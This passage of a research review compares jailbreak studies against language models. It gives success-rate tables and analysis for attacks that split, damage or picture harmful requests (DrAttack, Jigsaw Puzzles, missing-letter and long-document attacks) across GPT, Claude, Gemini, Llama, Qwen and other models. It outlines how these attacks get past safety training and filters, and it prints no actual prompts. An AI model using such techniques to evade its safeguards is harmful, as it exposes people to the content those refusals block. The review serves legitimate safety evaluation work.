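| Attempts | Repeated queries, any success counts | 5 per question in each of 3 runs, averaged | 1 in each of 9 conditions, averaged | 5 with each of 5 versions, averaged |
| Claude | Claude 2: 26 / 27; Claude 1: 47 / 48 | – | Haiku 4.5: 27; Sonnet 4.5: 36 | Haiku 4.5: 13 |
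| GPT | GPT-4: 80 / 63; GPT-3.5: 84 / 78 | GPT-4o: 67; GPT-4o-mini: 87; GPT-4 Turbo: 94 | GPT-5.2: 22; GPT-oss-20b: 32; GPT-oss-120b: 37; GPT-5.1: 39; GPT-4o-mini: 68; GPT-4.1: 80 | GPT-5.4-nano: 24; GPT-5.4-mini: 31 |
| Gemini | Pro: 80 / 79 | 1.5 Pro: 53 | 3 Pro: 78; 2.5 Flash: 84; 3 Flash: 87 | 2.5 Flash: 75; 3.1 Flash-Lite: 83 |
| Llama | Llama 2 7B: 37 / 50; Llama 2 13B: 44 / 62 | Llama-3.1-70B: 87 | – | Llama-3.2-11B: 49; Llama 4 Maverick: 57 |
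| Qwen | – | – | Qwen3-Next-80B: 44 | Qwen3.5-2B: 28; 4B: 44; 9B: 45; 35B: 62; Qwen3-VL-8B: 63 |
| Other | Vicuna 13B: 80 / 63; Vicuna 7B: 98 / 82 | – | MiniMax-M2: 39; Kimi K2 Thinking: 51; DeepSeek-V3.2: 72 | InternVL3.5-2B: 36; 8B: 46; InternVL3-8B: 56; InternVL3.5-4B: 65; 14B: 67; 38B: 76; Kimi K2.5: 90 |

The long-document figures are averages across the three ways of splitting a request and the three document lengths. The missing-letter figures are averages across all five versions of the attack, which avoids choosing the version that worked best on each model. The order of the models within a column is more informative than any comparison between columns.

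None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The newest OpenAI model in any of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Reza and colleagues used only to pick out harmful keywords for one of their extra tests.

### Claude and Gemini

Claude models were among the harder targets in all three studies that included them. Claude 2 had the lowest attack success rate in the DrAttack tests under both kinds of judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest among the 19 models that received requests with missing letters. In the long-document tests, GPT-5.2 was the hardest target, with Haiku 4.5 second and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fourth.

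The pattern has exceptions. When Wei and colleagues tried payload splitting in 2023, it worked on 59% of requests to Claude v1.3 and 34% to GPT-4. Sonnet 4.5 also gave far fewer safe replies in long documents. With no added text, it replied safely to 81% of the split requests, compared with 75% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. At 64,000 tokens, Sonnet's rate fell to 52% and Haiku's to 71%.

A low success rate could also mean that a model refuses odd-looking prompts even when they are harmless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, refused 69% of harmless requests in the image formats of *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. Reza and colleagues report no comparable test with damaged but harmless requests, so their results don't show how much of Haiku's resistance depends on recognising harm. Adding pictures related to the forbidden subject to the text-only attack lowered its success rate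 per attempt from 10% to 6% on Haiku, but raised it from 11% to 26% on GPT-5.4-nano.

Gemini models were easy targets in both 2026 studies, and Gemini Pro was among the easier ones for DrAttack. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest attack success rate in the Jigsaw Puzzles tests, both per attempt and per question. When Yang and colleagues put all the fragments in one message instead, GPT-4o became the hardest target, at 11%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was second, at 35%.

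Splitting only partly explains the high success rates on the newer Gemini models, because these models also answered many requests that were not split. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model in the long-document study that often answered requests stated whole. Its safe rate for these fell from 100% with no added text to 55% at 64,000 tokens, while no other model's rate fell below 89% at any length. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 88% of the requests in Reza and colleagues' run of FigStep, which prints the whole request legibly in an image.

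Wang and colleagues' re-test of DrAttack found a similar order among four models from the long-document study. The attack succeeded least often on Claude Haiku 4.5, then GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and, most often, Gemini 3 Pro. The long-document order was the same except that GPT-5.2 and Haiku were reversed. The two studies used different attacks, request collections and judges, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to the design of either one. But a family's vulnerability can depend on the attack. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable of the four models in both studies, yet when Geng and colleagues tried DRA, it worked on only 20% of requests to Gemini 3, compared with 98% to DeepSeek-V3.2.

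### Are more capable models easier targets?

More capable models should reassemble more requests, which would make them easier targets. But they may also be better at recognising what they have reassembled, and the product formula for damaged requests doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Some results support the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable to split prompts. Wei and colleagues' payload splitting worked on 9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34% to GPT-4. In Jigsaw Puzzles, some attempts on GPT-4o-mini failed because it had trouble joining the fragments. Yet the attack succeeded on 87% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini and 67% against the more capable GPT-4o, whose refusals stopped more attempts than GPT-4o-mini's mistakes did.

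Reza and colleagues provide the best evidence on size, because they tested four sizes of Qwen3.5 and five of InternVL3.5. In the version of their attack that combines text, images and related pictures, the best-of-five success rate rose from 71% on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 99% on the 35-billion one. They suggest that this attack can become more effective as models grow. But the text-only version's success rate fell from 84% to 57% in the same family. The next table gives success rates per attempt and includes results for FigStep, which they ran once per request.

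| Model | Whole request in an image (FigStep) | Damaged copies as text | Damaged copies as an image | Text, image and related pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 44% | 34% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3% | 22% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2% | 25% | 75% | 79% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 62% | 40% | 24% | 30% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 19% | 66% | 70% | 65% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6% | 46% | 22% | 56% |
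| InternVL3.5-14B | 7% | 63% | 71% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 11% | 74% | 75% | 79% |

When the request was legible in an image, attacks succeeded by far the most often on the smallest model in each family, and the larger models mostly resisted. When the request was a damaged copy, attacks usually succeeded most often on the largest models. This is consistent with safety training that worked better on plain requests in the larger models but did not extend as well to disguised ones.

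However, better reassembly can't explain the whole rise. When Reza and colleagues asked models only to restore damaged requests, accuracy improved with size, but even small models did well, so better reading could have raised the text version's success only a little. Reading copies from an image is harder, and some of the smallest models' low success rates there may reflect trouble reading the image.

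The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model is clearer evidence against the claim. The attack succeeded in 75% of attempts when all five copies were in an image and in only 25% when they were in text. On the 520 AdvBench requests, the best-of-five rates were further apart, at 96% and 24%. Text in an image is no easier to read than ordinary text, so easier reassembly can't explain the gap. The model seems to refuse less readily when the request comes through an image.

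The prompt's wording also affects which model size is more vulnerable. The milder instructions cut the attack's success rate on the 35-billion-parameter model from 98% to 78%, while the rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 86%. This made the smaller model the easier target, although the damaged copies and the models' ability to read them had not changed.

The DrAttack results on size also conflict. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 80%, as judged by humans, but raised it on Llama 2 from 37% to 44%. With 100 requests per model, the drop on Vicuna is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise on Llama 2 could easily be.

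In the long-document study, the effect of model size seemed to depend mainly on the length of the added text. GPT-oss-120b was slightly safer than GPT-oss-20b with no added text (91% versus 89%) but less safe at 64,000 tokens (40% versus 48%). The same reversal appeared when Fu and colleagues used all 520 AdvBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 showed a stronger reversal. Reassembly ability is again a poor explanation for the GPT-oss results, since both models combined harmless fragments almost perfectly at 64,000 tokens.

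Fu and colleagues also list their 15 models' scores for mathematics and for longer queries on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. The correlation between attack success and these scores is about 0.2 for mathematics and 0.3 for longer queries, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none. With only 15 models, chance often produces correlations of that size. Some models with nearly the same mathematics score had very different attack success rates.

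| Model | Mathematics score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1416 | 84% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1417 | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1425 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1427 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1433 | 72% |

OpenAI's later models resisted the attacks much better than its earlier ones. Attacks succeeded on 80% of split requests to GPT-4.1 but 22% to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also scores higher on both capability measures, so greater capability evidently doesn't have to make a model easier to attack. Google's models show no such trend. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models aren't always more resistant.

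GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash both reassembled harmless split requests almost perfectly, yet the attacks succeeded on 37% of the harmful ones for GPT-oss-120b and 87% for Gemini 3 Flash. Weak reassembly can protect a model, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Once a model can reliably put the pieces together, the attack's success rate depends on whatever makes the model refuse, which differs greatly between developers.

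### Why five attempts don't mean the same thing twice

Some of the differences between columns come from counting. In Jigsaw Puzzles, 66.81% of attempts on GPT-4o succeeded. If every attempt had that same independent chance, the per-question rate over five attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.6681)⁵ = 99.6%

The attack would then have failed all five times on fewer than one of the 189 questions. Yang and colleagues observed a per-question success rate of 89.42%, so it failed all five times on about 20. The failures must have clustered on certain questions. For example, if the attack never worked on one question in ten and worked 74% of the time on the rest, it would succeed on 67% of attempts and 90% of questions, which is close to the observed results.

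Because of the clustering, converting a per-attempt rate into a per-question rate requires the results for each question, and a model's rate depends on which questions the researchers chose. Most models in the Jigsaw Puzzles tests were especially vulnerable to requests for malware, but Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted them unusually well. A question set with more malware requests would have made Gemini look safer and most other models look worse.

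The number of attempts can change which of two models looks more vulnerable. With the text-only missing-letter attack, 60% of attempts on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded, compared with 46% on InternVL3.5-8B. When only the best of five attempts counted, the rates were 88.5% for Maverick and 89.7% for InternVL3.5-8B. Retries helped the attacker more against InternVL3.5-8B because its successes were spread over more requests.

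What counts as an "attempt" also varies from study to study. Yang and colleagues set the randomness of the output high, so the target could answer the same fragments differently each time. Reza and colleagues turned the randomness off and changed the damaged copies instead. Li and colleagues used a script that changed synonyms and chose between versions based on the target's earlier replies. There is no reason to expect five attempts to raise the success rate by the same amount under each method.

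### Judges, filters and fragment writers

The choice of judge can change the order of the models as well as the rates. People who read the DrAttack replies put the attack's success rate at 44% for Llama 2 13B and 80% for GPT-4. The GPT judge's rates for the two models were almost equal, at 62% and 63%. Disclaimers in the replies, which Li and colleagues blame for such differences, can't explain why the GPT judge's rate for Llama 2 was higher than the human readers' rate.

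Reza and colleagues used two judges for the closed models: GPT-5.4-mini, which was also one of the targets, and a classifier released with HarmBench. There is little sign that GPT-5.4-mini judged its own replies leniently. For the most successful attack on it, it counted 79.6% of requests as successes, and the classifier counted 78.8%. The judges disagreed far more about a rival attack, CS-DJ, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with rates of 75% and 45%. The size of the disagreement depends on the attack and the model, so a single correction for a strict or lenient judge wouldn't work.

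A stricter test can lower an attack's success rate even when the attack gets more attempts. In the main experiment, Jigsaw Puzzles succeeded on 99.65% of questions to GPT-4 with five attempts each. In the comparison with PAP and PAIR, it succeeded on 92% despite 15 attempts each. That comparison used different requests and a stricter judge, and either could have lowered the rate.

Provider filters make it harder to compare open and closed models. In the Jigsaw Puzzles tests, Llama-3.1-70B had only its safety training to protect it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro also had a filter that could block harmful prompts or replies. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the failed attempts on Gemini were stopped by the filter. The low attack success rate on Gemini is therefore good evidence that the product resisted the attack, but weaker evidence that the model would have done so without the filter.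 If the newer Gemini models were tested with weaker filters, that could explain part of the family's apparent decline in resistance.

The same problem affects the 2026 studies. Fu and colleagues reached all 15 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other providers. Google's cloud supplied the Claude and Gemini models and all six open ones, while OpenAI supplied its own closed models. Any reply that a provider blocked would have counted as safe. Reza and colleagues ran 12 of the 14 open models themselves and used outside services for the other two and all the closed models. Sending the same prompts to one open model with and without a provider's filter would show how much such filters affect the results.

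Another possible source of bias in the long-document study is that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite both wrote the fragments and judged the replies. Models from the same family may interpret its writing more easily. Fu and colleagues also tried fragments written by a Qwen model, which changed the results by 3.4 points on average, but they tested these only on GPT-oss-20b. Testing them on a Gemini model would have been a better check for family bias. Still, the attacks succeeded about 50 points more often on the Gemini models than on the Claude models, so a bias would have to be far larger than 3.4 points to explain the gap.

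The model that writes the fragments can affect which requests are tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite split all 100 requests in each of the three ways. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given the same instructions, produced valid fragments for only 72 requests in the two-piece form, 96 in the chain and 90 in the form with an unstated link. Fu and colleagues don't separate refusals from other failures, but if the newer model refused the most blatant requests, a benchmark built with it would lack the requests that target models are also most likely to refuse.
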